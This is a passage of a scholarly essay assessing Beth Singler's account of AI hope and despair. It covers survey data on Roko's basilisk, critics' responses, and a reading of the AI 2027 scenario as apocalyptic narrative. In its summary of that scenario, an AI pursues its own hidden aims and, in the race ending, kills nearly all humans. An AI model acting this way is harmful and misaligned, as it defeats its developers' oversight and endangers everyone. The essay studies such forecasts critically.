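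The pledge closely resembles tithing, including the commitment to give a tenth of one's income, but it has little to do with despair. Its wording is about doing good and does not mention AI, and Singler gives no example of anyone who took it out of fear. The pledge is therefore much more useful for understanding effective altruism than for understanding the basilisk.

Singler gives one example of the basilisk affecting a personal decision, though a hypothetical one. In a Twitter exchange in June 2018, someone wrote that if every child born from now on would suffer at the hands of an AI "in a Roko's basilisk way", they would choose not to have any. By then the basilisk was at least as much a joke as a source of terror. The musician Grimes had put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought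 them together* describes how the idea started their romance.

### The 2016 survey

Singler takes only demographic figures from the 2016 survey. She lists 662 people's sex at birth as "none", though they had evidently skipped the question. She does not use the survey's long section on the basilisk, which is the best available check on her example. The survey ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016. Its organiser, ingres (2016), counted 3,083 respondents and called it a "diaspora" survey because it also covered the blogs and groups LessWrong's members had moved to. About half of the respondents answered the main basilisk questions.

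| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | Yes | 5.1% |
| | Yes, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 23.1% |
| | No | 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt anxiety about it? | Yes | 8.8% |
| | Only because I worry about everything | 11.8% |
| | No | 79.4% |
| Are you worrying about it now? | Yes | 1.8% |
| | Only because I worry about everything | 3.7% |
| | No | 94.5% |

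Even the 5.1 per cent may be too high. Eight of the 75 people it counts had said they did not know what the basilisk was. Some survey respondents will also agree to anything, and the organiser regretted not asking, as a control, whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus.

The anxiety figures come from a question about whether people had ever felt any anxiety, even for a second, though RationalWiki takes them as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern". The question about current worry gives a combined figure of 5.5 per cent, and it came at the end of a section that was almost entirely about the basilisk.

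Another question covered the longest time respondents had spent worrying. Of the 1,518 people who answered it, 804 reported some worry, and 711 of those (88.4 per cent) had worried for an hour or less. The survey's published analysis gives this share as 93.8 per cent because it wrongly includes people who had never worried. Ninety-three people, or 6.1 per cent of all who answered, had worried for a day or more. Twenty-five had worried for at least a week, including four who had worried for years.

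Only 20.6 per cent of respondents said they had ever felt anxiety, yet about 53 per cent reported worrying for some length of time. Perhaps many counted time spent thinking about the problem as worrying, or ticked "a few seconds" because it was an option. Whatever the reason, the apparent extent of the fear depends heavily on the wording, and the share who reported longer periods of worry is a better guide to real distress than either total.

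The survey also bears on the charge about money. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, and so were people who had worried about it. The organiser thought that anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk probably worries about AI in general and donates for that reason. The data cannot show whether fear of the basilisk or this general worry led people to donate. But those who believed the argument gave only about 5 per cent of the total, in line with their numbers. The most common donation among those who had worried was $10, which was unlikely to satisfy an AI that demanded everything. The organiser warned that a single false answer could distort these sums, and found no good evidence that MIRI had profited overall.

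Respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk. This complicates an anthropology of anxiety because, although the idea came from LessWrong's culture, who feared it seems to have depended a good deal on individual disposition.

The survey's respondents were self-selected, and they answered nearly six years after the event. Only a fifth of those who said where they had read the argument named Roko's post. The people it hurt most may have left LessWrong, as Roko did. So the survey cannot be used to estimate how many people were frightened in July 2010, and it does not contradict the reports of nightmares. Those reports are easier to believe because 25 respondents worried for a week or more. A later LessWrong post, *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, still opens with a warning that it may distress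 readers.

Singler never says what share of the forum despaired, and her reading of the fear's form, with its judge, punishment and guilty knowledge, does not depend on that figure. But the numbers are evidence against treating LessWrong as a despairing community in contrast to a hopeful conference, because most of its members knew the argument, thought it was wrong and did not worry about it.

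## How the argument has been received and whether it applies to AI scenarios

Few scholars have discussed Singler's article in print, and nobody appears to have written a full reply. Geraci and Robinson were the first to comment, in their introduction to the *Zygon* symposium. They gave the article one sentence, reporting her claim that anxiety is at the root of both existential hope and existential fear. Singler's word is "despair" rather than "fear", and the two differ because a frightened person may still hope to avoid the disaster and work hard to do so.

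A 2024 essay about AI as a godlike, ghostly figure makes the fullest use of the article. It draws on both of Singler's cases and connects them with "enchanted determinism", Kate Crawford and Alexander Campolo's phrase for the belief that deep learning is magical and yet predicts with certainty. The essay also changes some of her findings. Singler reports that the conference skipped over the environmental cost of overpopulation, but the essay says the participants accepted the loss of Earth's resources as a necessary sacrifice. It attributes memes to LessWrong that she found mainly on Twitter, and it describes the basilisk as a banned topic, though the ban had ended years earlier. The essay accepts her conclusions without testing them.

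Other recent writers on AI and religion tend to cite different works by Singler, and only in passing. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) cites two of them on the religious language of the technology industry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a 2024 work by Singler in one sentence about competing pictures of what AI is. Her 2020 article on people who call themselves "blessed by the algorithm" received much more attention, including replies from four scholars in a special issue. No author of AI scenarios appears to have answered the 2019 article, and the objections most relevant to it were directed at other people.

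### Ali's objection

One of these objections appeared in the same issue. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”, or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes Geraci for leaving out race and colonialism. Geraci had said that a full history of Apocalyptic AI should connect the technology with ethnicity, among other things, but then set ethnicity aside. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks whom "our" includes. He thinks Geraci presents a Western belief as one shared by all humans.

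Ali's own thesis goes much further. He uses "White Crisis" to mean the anxiety that spreads among white people when others contest their dominance. He finds this anxiety in books such as Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) and suggests that talk of existential risk belongs to the same history. In his view, the "world" that seems about to end is the colonial order that Europeans began to build in 1492, and warnings about AI are a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for preserving it.

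The complaint about "our" is fair, although Geraci did compare Western attitudes to robots with Japanese ones. The larger thesis rests on a historical parallel. Ali can show that white writers have repeatedly predicted their own downfall, but this does not show that fear of AI is another example. The thesis would have better support if the fear were much weaker among people outside the West, or more common among people hostile to other races.

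The first complaint applies less to Singler than to Geraci. She notes that both her groups consist mostly of white men, limits her history of anxiety to the English-speaking West, and doesn't present either group as typical of humanity. But race plays no part in her explanation. She describes the despairing group as expecting humans to become inferior and dominated, and one could infer from Ali's argument that this prospect might particularly alarm people whose own group has long been dominant. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require a comparison group that neither of them studied.

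### Singler's later position

In 2019 Singler declined to judge whether anyone's forecast was true, but she came closer to doing so in a chapter with Fraser Watts of Cambridge. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI "a millenarian project" because the goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. They compare it with groups that, in times of social stress, await salvation from outside. They answer "Probably neither" to the question of whether AI will save or destroy us.

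That answer is itself a forecast, and the comparison with millenarian groups gives it little support, because something people have long waited for can still happen.

In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, a survey of Singler's recent research, Singler and Eiviler (2025) return to a more neutral method. They recommend "methodological agnosticism", in which the scholar sets aside whether a belief is true, and suspicion of hype, including "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology. These recommendations conflict, because calling a warning hype means judging that it exaggerates the danger, which an agnostic is not supposed to do.

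Singler and Eiviler's example of criti-hype also confuses two documents. They use the name "pause letter" for the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023, a single sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and did not ask for a pause. A separate letter, published by the Future of Life Institute in March, had asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The difference matters for judging the signatories' sincerity, because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not break a promise to stop when they signed the May statement and their companies went on building AI.

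In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, Singler places herself on a spectrum from existential hope to existential despair, terms from her 2019 paper. AI "Boomers", who want faster development, are at the hopeful end, and "Doomers", who fear an apocalypse, are at the other. Her own position depends on the issue. She objects to AI's environmental cost, its reliance on badly paid workers in poorer countries, and companies' use of authors' work without permission. She thinks she may be closest to the Doomers on the damage that AI-generated text does to human knowledge. She compares this damage to bindweed taking over a garden.

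This pessimism about AI has little to do with extinction. Her 2019 definition of existential despair included a future in which technology leaves humanity inferior, so a slow decline in human learning could count. But in the essay she describes a harm she believes has already begun, and cites current examples, such as a Catholic chatbot that recommended baptizing babies in Gatorade.

### AI 2027 as an apocalypse

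Singler's two cases were a set of talks and an online argument, whereas *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a long written story with dated events. It came out six years after her article, and the application of her ideas to it is this report's own.

Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, describes it as a scenario in which AI could become all-powerful by 2027 and go on to extinguish humanity. Wong's description covers one of the scenario's two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research, and each generation of systems helps build the next. Eventually its researchers find signs that the latest system is pursuing its own aims. In the "race" ending, the company continues because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AIs later kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown"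 ending, the company stops to build systems that people can understand and control better. Humanity survives and prospers, but a small committee holds enormous power.

The scenario contains much of what Singler describes. The end of the present order is very near, and the title gives the year. The AI is far beyond human understanding and decides whether humanity lives, as a god might. The story also includes a moral criticism of the present, since rivalry, secrecy and haste lead to the disaster, and readers could already see all three in 2025.

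The two endings of *AI 2027* resemble the Bible's conditional prophecies, since OpenBrain can slow down just as Nineveh could repent in the Book of Jonah. The scenario is a poor example of existential despair because it describes in detail how humanity might survive, and Geraci and Robinson's "fear" suits it better.

It is harder to show that the scenario calls readers to act. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were aiming for accuracy, not recommending either course, and they invited others to write competing scenarios. By that account, they were not prophets in Singler's sense. Still, the scenario follows one decision to extinction and another to survival, so readers hardly need to be told which to prefer.

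Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, offers a more detailed template, finding six steps in most stories of this kind: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a period of trials, a threat to human survival, an intervention that saves humanity, and a utopia. Several of these fit *AI 2027*, though the first does so only loosely, since the story opens with clumsy AI assistants in an ordinary world rather than a corrupt one. Thelot also says that in both Christian and AI stories the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive, but in *AI 2027* people reach the good future only by avoiding the cataclysm.

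The AI in the race ending does not judge anyone either. It kills people because they are in its way, whether or not they are virtuous. Roko's basilisk is much closer to the Last Judgement, because it would punish people who knew about it but did not help create it.

Thelot's template is also easy to satisfy. It allows a secular rescue in place of a divine one. Thelot's example is scientists who work out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid. Since asteroids do hit the Earth, a story can follow all six steps and still describe a real danger.

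### Probabilities, models and changing dates

The story follows one path, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors published forecasts alongside it that spread the probability of its main events over many years. Kokotajlo's own median date for the crucial advance was 2028 at publication, meaning he thought it as likely to come before that year as after it. Someone who reads only the title would think he was more certain than he was and expected the advance sooner than he did.

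They also published the models behind the dates, so outsiders could change the inputs, calculate new dates and find mistakes. A reader of Revelation can dispute an interpretation but has no inputs to change. One of the models extended a trend in the length of the tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal showed that one of this model's curves gave a date within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The authors accepted part of the criticism and revised the model.

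By November 2025 Kokotajlo was giving a date of around 2030, because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Changing a date does not by itself distinguish a forecaster from a religious prophet. William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return by March 1844, and when that did not happen his followers settled on 22 October. The reason for the change matters. A forecaster who uses measurements should move the date in either direction as new ones come in, and should lose confidence in the method if it keeps failing. Readers can use the published models to check whether forecasters do this, but publishing a model does not guarantee it, because people can adjust the assumptions until the model gives the date they already believed in.

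Singler's reading can help explain why *AI 2027* took the form of a story and why so many people found it gripping, but it is little help in predicting whether the trend in task length will continue.

### Does the resemblance discredit a forecast?

Thelot thinks that because warnings about AI resemble older prophecies, they matter less to policymakers than to people curious about old, buried fears. Singler never draws this conclusion, and it does not follow from her evidence.

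*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more careful version of the argument. It argues that because predictions of the end of the world have a poor record, anyone who makes a new one should show what sets it apart and why that makes it credible. Climate scientists can do this. In one review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and 10 got the amount about right. AI researchers, the post argues, have mostly overpromised. For example, the Japanese government put $850 million into its Fifth Generation computer project, which ended in 1992 with little to show. The post blames inherited religious stories for this habit, and concludes that the philosopher Toby Ord was unjustified in putting the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent for AI and only 0.1 per cent for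 climate change.

This argument is persuasive mostly because of the track record, and the resemblance to religion adds little. A reader who worked on climate pointed out that climate warnings can sound apocalyptic too, but the author still trusts them because the models have done well. The same reader objected that the comparison was uneven. Climate science had made successful intermediate predictions, such as rising temperatures, but so had some forecasters of AI progress, and neither predicted apocalypse had happened yet. Another reader noted that recent forecasts of AI progress had often been too cautious.

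The record of failed apocalypses is also weak evidence because nobody can look back on human extinction. As the essay's author acknowledges, anyone who checks a past prediction of it will find that it looks false. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the catastrophes that people expected industrial technology to bring. This list mixes different kinds of failure, since some of the warnings may have helped to prevent what they described, and the worst effects of warming were never predicted to arrive by now.

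Resembling religion is evidence against a forecast only if false forecasts do so more often than true ones. To use invented numbers, suppose one in ten warnings of catastrophe is sound, and 80 per cent of the unsound ones have an apocalyptic shape. If only 40 per cent of the sound ones have that shape, noticing it lowers the chance that a warning is sound from 10 per cent to about 5. If 80 per cent of the sound ones have it too, the chance stays at 10 per cent. A true warning of human extinction can hardly avoid describing a terrible danger, an end to the present order and some way of escape, so these features should be very weak evidence against it. A date worked out from scripture would be strong evidence against a forecast, because sound forecasts don't contain one.

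The usual reply to the critics is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. In Aesop's fable, the boy who had lied about the wolf is telling the truth when it finally comes, but the villagers have only his word to go on and good reason to doubt it. Origins matter in the same way when a forecast rests on someone's judgement, though the criticism does not apply to test results that anyone can repeat. Ord relied partly on surveys of AI researchers, and their estimates may be less reliable if they grew up on stories of machine gods.

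Even if inherited stories distort judgement, the direction isn't obvious. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that they make the danger from AI look larger. Lagerkvist and colleagues think they can make it look smaller. They studied public statements by well-known figures, including Altman, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and argue that these "AI prophets" borrow authority from a biblical pattern, perhaps without knowing it. A prophet in the Bible was a sign that God still cared, so even a prophecy of doom left room for hope. In the same way, an executive who warns about AI and promises to manage it makes the risk seem less threatening. If both accounts are right, a reader who notices the pattern still doesn't know whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

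Lagerkvist and colleagues also find the pattern too readily. They count Altman's "we'll see in the coming years" as prophetic, though they admit it may sound commonplace. When Harari denies being a prophet, they compare him with Amos, who also denied it. If speakers count as prophets whether they claim the role or deny it, the label gives little information about them. Lagerkvist and colleagues do not say that the warnings are false, and they leave it to later events to show which prophets were true.

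Other critics look at motives. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces speculation about AI to religious longing, science fiction, and an industry that profits from exaggeration. Religion News Service reports a similar view from Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who accept that some people who sign warnings about AI are sincere but think others use the danger to advertise how powerful their products are. This commercial motive is a good reason not to take a company's word for how powerful or dangerous its system is, but a weaker reason to dismiss researchers who have nothing to sell.

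### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 people argued about superintelligence with very little evidence from real systems. Some of the claims have since become testable, including those of sceptics. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) rejected the *AI 2027* scenario partly because AI had improved along a smooth curve, with no sudden acceleration. He measured this by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. But his figures stop in the third quarter of 2025, and the scenario puts its sharpest acceleration in 2027, which has not yet begun, so they are weak evidence against it. Whether the curve stays smooth through 2027 or shows a lasting break would test both his argument and the scenario.

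The people giving the warnings are now more varied than Singler's two groups. The signatories of the May 2023 statement on extinction include executives of large AI companies and Chinese scientists such as Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhang and Zeng are unlikely to be defending white dominance, which is a problem for Ali's thesis, although he could answer that they adopted an idea that began in the West. Their signatures make it harder to explain the fear by the culture of one small group, though they don't show that the forecast is true.

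Such forecasts can affect what happens once governments take them seriously. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He argues that some of the worst disruption may come from people expecting advanced AI, before the technology arrives. Singler made a related point when she asked scholars to study prophecy as action. A government that believed the race ending of *AI 2027* might hurry its companies for fear of a rival. It might instead slow them down, and the forecast could then fail because people had listened to it, as Jonah's prophecy did.
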